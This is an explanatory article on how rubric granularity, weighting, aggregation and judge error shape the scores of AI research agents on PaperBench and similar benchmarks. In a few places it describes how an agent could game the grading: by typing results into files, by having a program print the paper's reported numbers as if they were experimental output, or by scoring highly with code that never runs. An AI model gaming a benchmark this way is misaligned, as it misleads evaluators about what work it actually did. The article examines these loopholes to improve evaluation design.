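# How rubric granularity, weighting and aggregation shape the headline scores of AI research agents

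## How a grading tree turns pass/fail marks into one score

An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a code interpreter and a web browser, to work through a research task on its own over many steps. The task may be to reproduce the experiments in a published paper or to run new ones. The agent produces a folder of code, logs and results, which no simple program can compare with an answer key. Evaluators therefore often grade the work on each task with a rubric, a set of criteria arranged as a list or a tree. They mark each criterion as met or not met and take a weighted average of the marks to get a percentage. Averaging these percentages over tasks usually gives the headline score, the single number people use to report results and compare agents. This score depends on both what the agent did and how the evaluators built the rubric.

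*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a large scale. The benchmark, which OpenAI released in April 2025, consists of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all selected for a talk or a spotlight. The agent receives a paper and a short addendum of clarifications from its authors, and must replicate the empirical results from scratch. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code. It does not see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what matters most.

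The agent must hand in a code repository containing a script named reproduce.sh, which runs every experiment. When the agent stops, the evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine with one graphics processor and run the script. A result counts as replicated only if this second run produces it, which guards against numbers that the agent typed into a file while it was working. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for the rerun. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which is very little for papers that would take a human expert several days. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a reimplementation in the UK government's open collection of AI evaluations, also uses one program to run the agent and another to score the submission in a clean environment.

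### Leaf criteria and requirement types

Each PaperBench rubric is a tree. Its root is the broadest requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The rubric's writers split this into a branch for each main contribution, then keep splitting the branches until they judge that an expert who knows the paper could check each requirement in less than 15 minutes. The requirements at the bottom of the tree are called leaf criteria, and only these receive a direct mark, which is 1 if the submission meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.

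One of the 20 papers introduces "functional reward encodings", a reinforcement learning technique, and its rubric has a leaf criterion five levels below the root. To meet it, the code must sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. The levels above this leaf cover, from lowest to highest, the encoder network, the larger network that contains it, the model architecture, the paper's methods as a whole, and the paper. Each tree took several weeks to write in collaboration with one of the paper's original authors, and the 20 trees together have 8,316 leaves.

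Human experts needed tens of hours to mark that many criteria for a single submission, so Starace and colleagues gave the work to a judge, a language model that decides whether each criterion is met. Their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, cost about $66 per submission. Measured against human experts' marks, it achieved an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The judge is good but fallible, and its errors affect the agents' scores, so Inspect Evals advises users to keep the same judge whenever they compare agents.

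PaperBench also labels each leaf criterion with a requirement type, according to whether it checks that code was written, that code was executed, or that results matched. The instructions to the agents explain the types with a toy paper whose only finding is that "strawberry" contains three r's. A submission earns one mark for a script that counts the letter, another if reproduce.sh runs that script, and a third if the output file then contains the number 3. The real criteria are more demanding. Those below come from Starace and colleagues and concern research on forecasting which examples a language model will forget when engineers update it.

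| Requirement type | Example of a leaf criterion | Files the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | The code generates a model's predictions on a given test set, grades them by exact match and builds two datasets from them | Documentation, source code, reproduce.sh |
| Code executed | The rerun evaluates one forecasting method on every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning setup, and records the F1 scores | Documentation, source code, reproduce.sh, log of the rerun |
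| Results matched | The recorded scores show that removing one term from the method lowers average F1 in every setup | Documentation, reproduce.sh, log of the rerun, output files |

For a result criterion, the judge reads the outputs and the log but not the source code, which keeps it focused on what the rerun produced. However, a program that merely printed the paper's reported results into a new file could look like a successful experiment. Starace and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out loopholes in an evaluation with so many criteria.

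The benchmark grades whether an agent wrote the code correctly, executed it, and matched the paper's results. Starace and colleagues write that a rubric made only of result criteria would be possible, since matching the results replicates the paper by definition. The criteria for writing and executing code are there to give partial credit. Without them, an agent that wrote most of the code correctly and failed at the last step would score the same as an agent that did nothing, and the score would not reflect gradual progress. A rubric made only of code criteria is also conceivable, because fully correct code would yield the right results when run, but in practice nobody can establish that code is fully correct without running it.

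Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, makes a similar case with a customer-service agent. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and the results should reflect that difference. Partial credit is also useful in training, because a model has little to learn from a reward that is almost always zero. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent, Faraday, whose training reward comes from a judge with a separate rubric for each task. Each of the 310 tasks, drawn from 100 papers, requires the agent to recreate a missing figure by running real experiments.

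Because partial credit counts toward the score, a score of 40% does not mean that the agent replicated 40% of the paper's findings. It may have replicated none of them. The agents in PaperBench's first tests earned nearly all their credit for code.

### From marks to a percentage

Every node in the tree has a weight, which sets how much it counts relative to its siblings, the other nodes under the same parent. PaperBench weights nodes by their importance to the paper, not their difficulty, so an easy step can count more than a laborious one. Agents know from their instructions that importance affects their credit, but they do not know the weights.

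The score then travels upwards. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

$$S(p) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\,S(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

Here $c$ runs over the children of the parent $p$, $w_c$ is a child's weight and $S(c)$ is its score. A leaf's score is its mark, 0 or 1. Repeating the calculation level by level gives a score at the root. This is the partial-credit score, the weighted share of criteria met, from 0 to 100%. PaperBench calls it the Replication Score.

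There is a shortcut that shows how much any one leaf matters. Divide each node's weight by the total for its group of siblings, so that the weights in the group add up to 1. Then multiply these normalised weights along the route from the leaf to the root:

$$\pi(\ell) = \prod_{v} \frac{w_v}{\sum_{u} w_u}$$

In this product, $v$ runs over the leaf $\ell$ and its ancestors below the root, and $u$ runs over $v$ and its siblings. The result, $\pi(\ell)$, is the leaf's path weight, its share of the whole score. The path weights of all leaves add up to 1, and the partial-credit score is the sum of the path weights of the leaves the agent met.

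The simplest grading tree is a flat list, which has only one level. *Autorubric* (2026) describes one such design, ResearcherBench, in which AI researchers wrote 6 to 21 criteria for each of 65 questions and weighted each criterion from 1 (a nice-to-have detail) to 3 (a core finding). A criterion's path weight is its own weight divided by the total weight of all criteria for that question.

Suppose a paper introduces a new way to train an image classifier and reports that it beats the standard method. The paper also reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see whether the gain depends on it. The rubric tree has three branches: setup (weight 1), the main experiment (weight 3), and the ablation (weight 1). One agent's submission receives these marks.

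| Branch | Leaf criterion | Type | Weight | Path weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Code prepares the dataset | Code written | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Setup | Code implements the standard method | Code written | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Main experiment | Code implements the new method | Code written | 1 | 12% | 1 |
| Main experiment | Rerun trains both methods and records accuracy | Code executed | 1 | 12% | 1 |
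| Main experiment | New method is more accurate | Results matched | 3 | 36% | 0 |
| Ablation | Code removes the component | Code written | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| Ablation | Rerun trains the reduced version | Code executed | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| Ablation | Accuracy falls without the component | Results matched | 2 | 10% | 0 |

The setup branch scores 2/2, or 1. The main experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0)/5, or 0.4, and the ablation scores (1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.25. At the root, the weighted average is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.25)/5 = 0.49. The path weights of the five leaves marked 1 add up to the same score, 10 + 10 + 12 + 12 + 5 = 49%.

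The agent met five of the eight criteria (62.5%) but scored 49%, because the criteria it missed counted for more of the score. Six of the leaves have a weight of 1, but their path weights range from 5% to 12%, because a leaf's weight is relative to its siblings and its branch has its own weight. Leaf weights alone therefore don't show how much each leaf contributes to the score.

An all-criteria test uses the same marks, but a task passes only when the agent meets every required criterion. The all-criteria pass rate is the share of tasks that pass. This submission fails because it misses three criteria. A submission that missed only the ablation's result would also fail, although its partial-credit score would be 90%.

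An outcome check is a pass/fail test of the final result, with no credit for intermediate steps. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Software benchmarks often work this way. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. For the invented paper, an outcome check might test only whether the new method beats the standard one in the rerun. The submission fails that check too. If the new method had come out ahead but the ablation was still unfinished, the submission would have passed the outcome check, scored 85% on partial credit and still failed the all-criteria test.

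### Four choices behind the percentage

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid as theirs. Anyone who builds such a score has to decide how to divide the task into criteria, how to weight them, how to combine the marks into a task score, and how to average over tasks and runs. Each decision can change the final score even when the agent's work is the same.

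The same submission can get different scores depending on how the rubric's writer divides and weights the criteria. Suppose the writer splits the criterion "rerun trains both methods" into one leaf for each method, both with weight 1. The submission meets both, so the main experiment's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the overall score rises from 49% to 55%. If the writer instead kept the original leaves but lowered the main result's weight from 3 to 1, the overall score would be 65%.

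How scores are combined makes a larger difference here. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint slides, describes a stricter rule from Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for web-search agents. Under that rule, some children are critical. A parent scores the average of its non-critical children if every critical child has a full score, and 0 otherwise. If the main result were the tree's only critical leaf, the main experiment would drop to 0 and the whole submission to 25%. *PPT-Eval* uses a milder rule because the stricter one often failed to reward partial progress.

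Averaging turns task scores into the headline score. PaperBench uses a per-task average, so every paper counts equally, however many criteria it has. The alternative is a pooled average over the criteria of all tasks, so tasks with more criteria count more. If an agent meets all 10 criteria of one task and none of the 90 criteria of another, the per-task average is 50% and the pooled average is 10%.

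The averaging rule must also cover tasks for which an agent returns nothing. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 123 financial research questions in *FinFIRST* and reported both partial credit and an all-criteria pass rate. Claude Opus 5 led on partial credit, with 87.61% against 85.92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Sol led on the all-criteria pass rate, with 71.54% against 69.11%. The order on partial credit depends on how missing answers are counted. GPT-5.6 Sol had no valid output for six questions and Claude Opus 5 for one, and Wang and colleagues counted those as failures on every criterion. Over only the questions that each model answered, GPT-5.6 Sol leads on both measures, with partial credit of about 90.3% against 88.3% for Claude Opus 5. Counting a missing answer as zero is still defensible, since a user who receives nothing has been badly served.

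## Deciding how finely to divide the task

In the invented image-classifier rubric, splitting one execution leaf into two raised the submission's score from 49% to 55% because the writer put the new leaves beside the existing ones under the main experiment. Execution then held two of the six units of weight there instead of one of five. If the writer had kept the original criterion as a node with a weight of 1 and put the two new leaves beneath it, the score would have stayed at 49%.

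### Splitting in a list and in a tree

The writer of a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria might decide that one is too broad and replace it with ten narrower ones. In a flat list, all 19 criteria then count equally. In a tree, the old criterion becomes a parent and keeps its 10% weight, which is split among its ten children.

| | Before the split | After, flat list | After, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
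| Share of the score held by the divided requirement | 10% | 53% | 10% |
| Share held by each other requirement | 10% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Score of an agent that meets everything else and no part of it | 90% | 47% | 90% |
| Score of an agent that meets everything else and half its parts | 90% | 74% | 95% |
| Score of an agent that meets all its parts and nothing else | 10% | 53% | 10% |

In the flat list, the divided requirement now counts ten times as much as any other. Its share of the whole score grows only about fivefold because the list is now longer, but in a long list the growth is close to tenfold. With 100 criteria at the start, for example, the share rises from 1% to 9.2%. In the tree, the split changes the score only when an agent has done part of the requirement, and crediting partial work is the reason for splitting it.

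*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes the same problem in rubrics that weight all criteria equally. Several minor style criteria can together outweigh factual correctness, and an answer can earn credit more than once for the same recommendation if several criteria cover it.

A list can avoid this if its writers fix the weight of each topic before they count the criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria in categories with set weights. The assumptions category is worth 7% of the score and has seven criteria. Two of them apply only to some tasks, and when they don't apply, the other five share the full 7%. A single criterion can be worth from 0.08% (the file has the right extension) to 10.36% (the final calculation is accurate).

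The difference between scoring with a list and with a tree can be modest. *RePro* (Zhou, Yao et al., 2025) scored two systems on PaperBench's code criteria, once with the tree's weights and once at the level of the leaves. PaperCoder, an earlier system, got 45.1% with the tree and 41.2% on the leaves. The paper's own system, also called RePro, got 62.6% and 61.0%, so its lead was 17.5 points with the tree and 19.8 on the leaves. Both systems completed fairly similar shares of the work in large and small branches. An agent that finished one heavily divided branch and neglected the rest would show a much larger difference between the two scores.

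A tree also protects weights only between groups of siblings. Within a group, the number of siblings affects each one's share, just as it does in a list. Suppose an experiment has 12 training runs, each with a weight of 1, and one conclusion with a weight of 2. If all 13 leaves share one parent, the conclusion is worth 2/14, or 14% of the experiment. If the runs are first grouped under a node with a weight of 1, the conclusion is worth 2/3, or 67%. The leaves and the conclusion's assigned weight are the same in both rubrics, so readers need to see the intermediate levels as well as the leaves to know how much each leaf counts.

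### Where PaperBench stops

Rubric writers need a rule for when to stop dividing a task. PaperBench's 15-minute rule limits the time an expert needs to check a leaf, which can differ greatly from the time needed to do the work. Checking that a learning rate is correct and checking that a long training run took place may each take a few minutes, though the run itself takes far longer than setting the rate.

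Other benchmarks use different rules for when to stop dividing. In *AutoSOTA* (2026), a language model writes the rubric tree and stops dividing a node once its weight falls below a threshold or the tree reaches a maximum depth. This avoids spending effort on criteria that barely affect the score. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which evaluates agents on physics research, uses exactly twenty criteria per case, each worth half a point. Each criterion therefore counts for the same share of the score in every case, but the writers must divide a large project into as many criteria as a small one.

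PaperBench's rule produces trees of very different sizes. The smallest has 69 leaves and the largest 1,963. The median is 192, and the five largest trees hold 65% of all 8,316 leaves. Adding up the counts that Starace and colleagues give for each paper produces this breakdown by requirement type:

| Requirement type | Leaves | Share of all leaves | Share without the largest tree |
|---|---|---|---|
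| Code written | 3,674 | 44% | 56% |
| Code executed | 4,076 | 49% | 36% |
| Results matched | 566 | 7% | 9% |

Execution leaves are the most common type for one paper, which studies neural networks that learn to solve differential equations (physics-informed neural networks). Of its 1,963 leaves, 1,815 check that code ran. At the other extreme, 872 of the 921 leaves for the paper on forecasting forgotten examples check that code exists. Result leaves range from 1% of the total for the physics paper to 41% for a paper on adapting image generators to new data. These percentages count every leaf equally, whatever its weight in the score.

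Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, examined what PaperBench's leaves require. About 1,273 of the physics paper's leaves come from a single grid of experiments, which combines four equations, four network widths, five learning rates and three optimisers. The grid has 240 combinations, with about five leaves for each. For another paper, on adapting language models that users can reach only through an interface, 71 leaves (25% of the rubric) require the agent to calculate and save costs for different datasets and versions of the method.

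A programmer can cover a grid like this with a few nested loops, so a paper with many leaves isn't necessarily difficult. In early results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 24.8% on the physics paper and 12.4% on the paper with only 69 leaves, while OpenAI's o1 scored 14.9% and 24.6%. If leaf count measured difficulty, both models should have done worse on the physics paper, which has the larger rubric, but only o1 did.

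Tree size has a limited effect on PaperBench's headline score because each paper counts for 5% of the average, however many leaves its tree has. An average leaf is worth 0.05% of its paper's score in the physics tree and 1.4% in the smallest tree. Averaging over all leaves pooled together would instead give the physics paper almost a quarter of the total.

### Leaves that pass and fail together

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) separates redundant criteria from dependent ones. It suggests removing a criterion and asking whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. If only the allocation of points changes, the criterion was redundant. "Code compiles" and "passes tests" are dependent, because code that does not compile cannot pass, but they are not redundant, because code can compile and still fail its tests.

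Research tasks have many such dependencies. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one model that fails to load can make an agent fail several later criteria. In the invented image-classifier rubric, the leaf for preparing the dataset has a path weight of only 10%. But an agent without the dataset cannot train either method, compare them or run the ablation, so it also loses the four leaves for execution and results, which carry another 63%. In total, it loses 73% of the score, about seven times the leaf's path weight.

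Dependencies can also multiply credit. One working function for recording costs can help an agent meet dozens of the 71 cost leaves. The tree's weights cap the credit from each branch, but if leaves in different branches use the same component, the weights don't cap the total credit that depends on it.

This weakens one argument for fine division. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small number, but reply that the benchmark tests thousands of individual requirements. Those requirements would amount to thousands of separate pieces of evidence only if the marks were independent. A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much correlation matters. If $n$ equally weighted marks have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry as much information as

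$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent marks. With 1,000 leaves and a correlation of just 0.1, the result is about 10. The correlation in PaperBench may be higher or lower, but a grid of near-identical runs gives good reason to expect that it is well above zero.

PaperBench records dependencies only through the order of siblings, with later ones depending on earlier ones. For instance, a leaf about a result comes after the leaves about the method that produces it. The order does not specify which earlier leaves are necessary, and the score calculation does not use it. The judge sees some preceding criteria for context but marks each leaf separately, so a submission can receive credit for a result and none for the code behind it. As future work, Starace and colleagues suggest dependency graphs, which would link each criterion to its prerequisites.

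*Interlock* (2026), which concerns agents on long tasks, has a working version. A criterion earns credit only if it and all its declared prerequisites are met:

$$\widetilde{m}_i = m_i \prod_{j \in D_i} \widetilde{m}_j$$

Here $m_i$ is the judge's mark for criterion $i$, $D_i$ is the set of its prerequisites, and $\widetilde{m}_i$ is its final credit. Because the credit for each prerequisite already reflects its own prerequisites, a failure early in a chain removes the credit for everything after it. Suppose the judge marks the code for an experiment as wrong but its execution and result as correct. With equal weights, an ordinary average gives 67%, while the dependency rule gives 0.

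The 0 is right if the agent reached the reported number by some other route, but wrong if the judge misread the code, and the dependency rule makes such mistakes lower the score more. Suppose a submission meets all three criteria in a chain, and the judge recognises a met criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors. The expected score is 90% under an ordinary average. Under the dependency rule, the three criteria receive credit 90%, 81% and 73% of the time, so the expected score falls to 81%.

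The links between criteria also need care. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) allows a core criterion to be a prerequisite for an optional one but not the reverse, so failing an optional criterion cannot block credit for a core one. In the physics benchmark, the evaluator rechecks decisions that affect the score, including the effects of unresolved prerequisites. Without such a check, an error in marking an early criterion can carry over to the criteria that depend on it.

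### Smaller questions for the judge

Besides allowing partial credit, finer division gives judges narrower questions, which are easier to answer. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) introduced failures into research agents' work and tested how well language-model judges detected them. Judges caught more failures when they examined single steps or parts of an answer than when they assessed the whole at once. Explicit rubrics also helped them judge final answers, by as much as 33.7 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had mixed effects when judges had to follow the agent's process over many steps. In tests on instruction following, *RubricEval* (2026) likewise found that judges were more accurate when they checked criteria one at a time than all in one pass.

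A finely divided rubric requires a separate model call for every criterion. To reduce the number of calls, Starace and colleagues tried "pruning" a rubric. They cut the tree at a chosen depth and merged the text of everything below each cut into a single item, which the judge scored anywhere between 0 and 1. A merged item keeps the weight of the node it replaces, so the other branches count for as much as before.

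On one submission, for a paper whose rubric has 361 leaves, cutting the tree at depth 3 made grading about ten times cheaper, which would reduce PaperBench's usual $66 per submission to about $7. The score was close to the one from the full rubric, and the judge performed only slightly worse. But Starace and colleagues report that pruning gave unsatisfactory results in other cases. A similar total also doesn't prove that the judge assessed each part correctly, because generous marks in one branch can cancel harsh ones in another.

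Starace and colleagues expect that better judges will need less detailed rubrics, and that evaluators will increasingly grade whole subtrees. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, during training, a model writing criteria for a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters learned to make them more precise. Judges with up to 32 billion parameters worked with vaguer criteria, but the models trained with the small judge's precise criteria turned out better. A coarse rubric may therefore be workable with a capable judge and still not be the best choice.

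Clearer wording can help where further splitting would not, but adding text does not necessarily make a criterion more precise. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short examples inside the criteria raised agreement between judges and human experts by up to about four points. When a language model rewrote the same criteria at greater length, agreement fell by roughly 20 points.

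### How judge errors enter the score

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a criterion that the submission meets, or accept one that the submission does not meet. Let $p$ be the true score, the weighted share of criteria that the submission really meets. The true-positive rate $t$ is the fraction of met criteria that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the fraction of unmet criteria that it accepts by mistake. The judge then awards $p \times t$ in deserved credit and $(1-p) \times f$ in undeserved credit, so the expected score is

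$$\text{observed score} = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this relation for the share of answers that a judge accepts. The relation also holds for a weighted rubric if the judge is equally accurate on criteria with large and small path weights.

If a judge accepts 90% of met criteria and 10% of unmet ones, an agent with a true score of 5% receives 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% in deserved credit and 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% in undeserved credit. Its observed score is 14%, nearly three times the true one, and about two thirds of that comes from the judge's mistakes.

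| True score | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 100% | 90% |

Low scores come out too high because most criteria are unmet and the judge has many chances to accept one wrongly. High scores come out too low because most criteria are met and the judge has many chances to reject one wrongly. Differences between agents also shrink, with every 10 points of true difference measured as only 8.

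Adding leaves reduces the random scatter around the observed score but does not remove this bias. If the leaves count equally and the judge's errors are independent, the scatter for this judge has a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.6 points for 69 leaves and 0.7 points for 1,963. In both cases the scores centre on 14% rather than the true 5%. Finer criteria reduce the bias only if they are easier to judge, so that $t$ rises or $f$ falls.

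Even the scatter may shrink more slowly than this, because the errors are not fully independent. When a submission is too long for PaperBench's judge to read at once, the judge ranks the files by relevance to the criterion and reads only the top ten. If it overlooks an important file, it can make the same mistake on every leaf that concerns that file.

*RubricAtlas* (2026) shows the difference between random variation and bias. Two judges separately marked 989 reports by research agents, with 81,469 checks in common. They agreed on 85.4% of the checks, but one judge accepted 56% and the other 48%, and the stricter judge's scores were 8.0 points lower on average. When one judge marked the same reports again, scores varied by about 4.1 points for a single report but only 0.42 points for an average over 98 tasks. Averaging therefore removed most of the random variation but not the difference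 between judges.

The agents' order was much more stable than their scores. The second judge reversed only one of the 36 pairs of agents that the first judge had placed more than one point apart. A bias like this, shared across agents, does little harm when the same judge marks every agent, but it matters a lot when someone compares scores from different judges or reads 14% as a measure of how much work an agent completed.

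With known error rates, an evaluator can solve the equation for the true score:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed score} - f}{t - f}$$

In the example, (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) recovers the true score of 5%. In practice, the evaluator must estimate $t$ and $f$ from a sample that humans have also marked, and low scores are sensitive to small errors in $f$. If the judge accepts 12% of unmet criteria instead of the estimated 10%, an observed 14% corresponds to a true score of 2.6%.

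Lee and colleagues calculate that getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human-marked examples when the judge wrongly accepts 30% and wrongly rejects 10%, and the observed score is 30%. The same judge would be expected to give 30% to an agent that met no criteria.

PaperBench reports F1 scores for each requirement type, not $t$ and $f$. Starace and colleagues compared the o3-mini judge's marks with human marks on attempts at five papers. The judge's F1 was 0.72 on code criteria, 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on results. It was therefore least reliable on code, where the first agents earned nearly all their credit. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found judges less reliable on coding by agents than on other kinds of work.

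The formula cannot use an F1 score directly, because F1 does not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. Two judges with an F1 of 0.72 could push the same agent's score in opposite directions. Correcting a PaperBench score requires the underlying human and automatic marks, preferably for submissions like the agent's. Some of the five-paper sample came from modified versions of the original researchers' code, which may not resemble code that an agent writes from scratch.

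### Two marks or three

An evaluator can allow a mark between "met" and "not met" instead of splitting a criterion further. Sharma and colleagues tested this option on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for agents that search the web and write long reports. It has 101 tasks, each with a flat list of 20 to 43 criteria. Experts weighted the criteria from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults such as factual errors.

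With three levels, a criterion scores 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if the report partly satisfies it and 0 otherwise. For the two-level version, Sharma and colleagues changed every "partly satisfied" to "not satisfied", but they could as easily have changed it to "satisfied". Because 0.5 is halfway between 0 and 1, the scores under that more lenient rule can be calculated from the published ones.

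| Agent | Three levels | Two levels, partial counts as 0 | Two levels, partial counts as 1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% | 73.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% | 73.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% | 64.5% |

The strict rule lowers the scores by 6 to 8 points, and strict scores are 12 to 16 points below lenient ones. How partly satisfied criteria are marked therefore has a large effect on the scores, but the three agents rank in the same order in every column.

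Agreement with human experts changed more. The F1 score, averaged over the possible marks, fell from 0.72–0.76 with two levels to 0.53–0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial marks add ambiguity without distinguishing agents any better. The ranking supports their claim about distinguishing agents, but the two F1 ranges are not directly comparable. Random guessing among equally common marks would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three, so much of the drop could come from having an extra option.

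*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) recommends keeping three levels. It ranked language models by how well they judged agents' use of software tools, and found almost no correlation (0.03) between the rankings under three levels and two. However, its two-level version counted every 0.5 as a correct judgement, which favoured the judges that most often avoided a clear decision. The change in rankings is therefore stronger evidence against that conversion rule than against two-level marks, since a judge that must choose between "met" and "not met" from the start has no middle option.

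## Dividing the weight among writing code, running it and matching results

PaperBench's headline score combines credit for writing code, running it and matching a paper's results. Starace and colleagues also report a separate score for each of these requirement types. To compute the code score, for example, they keep only the code leaves in each tree, rescale the remaining weights so that siblings still add up to 1, and average upwards as usual. An agent with a code score of 35% has met 35% of the code criteria by weight.

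These results date from 2025. Each model worked in one or both of two set-ups. BasicAgent lets the model use its tools until it decides to stop or 12 hours have passed. IterativeAgent prevents the model from stopping early and tells it to take one small step at a time. Machine learning PhD holders and students also attempted a few of the papers. The last row gives their best of three attempts on each of three papers.

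| Model and set-up | Code written | Code executed | Results matched | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BasicAgent | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
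| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Humans, best of three, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Starace and colleagues conclude that the models are good at writing a lot of code but not at integrating it, testing it or getting it to run. The three rows for o1 show that the headline score only loosely tracks those later steps. Moving o1 from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent raised its headline score by 11 points, from 13.2% to 24.4%. Its code score more than doubled, but its execution score fell from 5.7% to 4.5% and it still matched no results. When the time limit was extended to 36 hours, o1 ran more of its code and matched some results for the first time, but its headline score rose by only 1.6 points.

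### How much of the score comes from code

PaperBench does not weight requirement types directly. The rubric writers weight each node against its siblings, and code's share of the total depends on thousands of these choices. Starace and colleagues publish the number of leaves of each type but not their combined weight. Anyone with the rubric files could calculate the exact share by adding up the path weights of the code leaves in each tree and averaging over the 20 papers, and the published scores allow an estimate without that calculation.

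If an agent earns almost nothing outside code, its headline score is roughly its code score multiplied by code's share of the weight, so dividing the headline score by the code score estimates that share. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BasicAgent, the estimate is 21.0/35.4, or 0.59. For the other agents with very little execution or result credit, it ranges from 0.51 to 0.64.

These ratios are slightly too high, because they attribute all the credit to code. A small correction helps. If $H$ is the headline score, $C$ the code score and $x$ the agent's average on the other two types, then code's share is

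$$w_C = \frac{H - x}{C - x}$$

The value of $x$ must lie between the agent's result score and its execution score. For Sonnet, that range is 0.7 to 1.8, which puts code's share at 57–59%. The figures for o1 in IterativeAgent give 51–56%. Leaf counts suggest a similar share, since in the average paper 53% of the leaves concern code, 33% execution and 14% results. (Execution's share is larger in the pooled count of all 8,316 leaves because the physics paper dominates that count.) Code probably accounts for between 50% and 60% of the headline score.

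The estimate can't be exact, because each type score comes from a tree with the other types removed. In the invented image-classifier rubric, code leaves hold 37% of the weight, execution leaves 17% and result leaves 46%. The submission's code score is 100% and its result score is 0. Its execution score is 75%, because the setup branch has no execution leaves and drops out, leaving the main experiment's branch with three times the weight of the ablation's. Recombining the type scores gives 37 + 0.17 × 75 = 49.75%, while the true score is 49%. Across 20 papers, differences in code's share complicate the estimate further, because an agent that does well on code-heavy papers will have a higher ratio.

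An agent could therefore get a high score without running anything. A submission with no reproduce.sh script automatically scores 0 on every execution and result leaf, but perfect code would still earn it code's full share, about 50–60%, well above the humans' 41.4%.

However, that human score covers only three papers, and code seems to count for less in those. The same formula, applied to the human scores, puts code's share there at 40–51%. On these papers, perfect code that never ran would still outscore the best human attempts, probably by a few points, unless execution held more than about nine tenths of the remaining weight. It would do so without reproducing any of the papers' findings, although the humans had reproduced some.

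### Scores in 2026

Scores on the full benchmark have since risen. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AiScientist, a system in which several specialised agents share plans, logs and results through files. AiScientist scored 33.73% with the model GLM-5 and 30.52% with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 29.45%.

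The rise from 21.0% to 33.73% does not measure progress, because Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of o3-mini, gave agents 24 hours and used a different graphics processor. They also ran Gemini 3 Flash in BasicAgent, where it scored 19.26%, less than the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored in 2025. A stricter judge would explain the lower score, but nobody has tested this by grading the same submissions with both judges.

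Chen and colleagues do not report scores by requirement type. If code still carries 50–60% of the weight, an agent could reach 33.73% with a code score of 56–67% and no other credit, or with weaker code and some successful experiments. AiScientist's score of 58.76% with GLM-5 on the physics paper favours the second possibility, because 92% of that paper's rubric leaves check that code ran. Unless the few code leaves have very large weights, part of the credit must have come from running experiments.

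Evidence from another benchmark suggests that the later steps are still harder. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 93 reproduction tasks from 12 research areas. The agents often built plausible models and ran simulations with each field's own software, but validation was their weakest stage.

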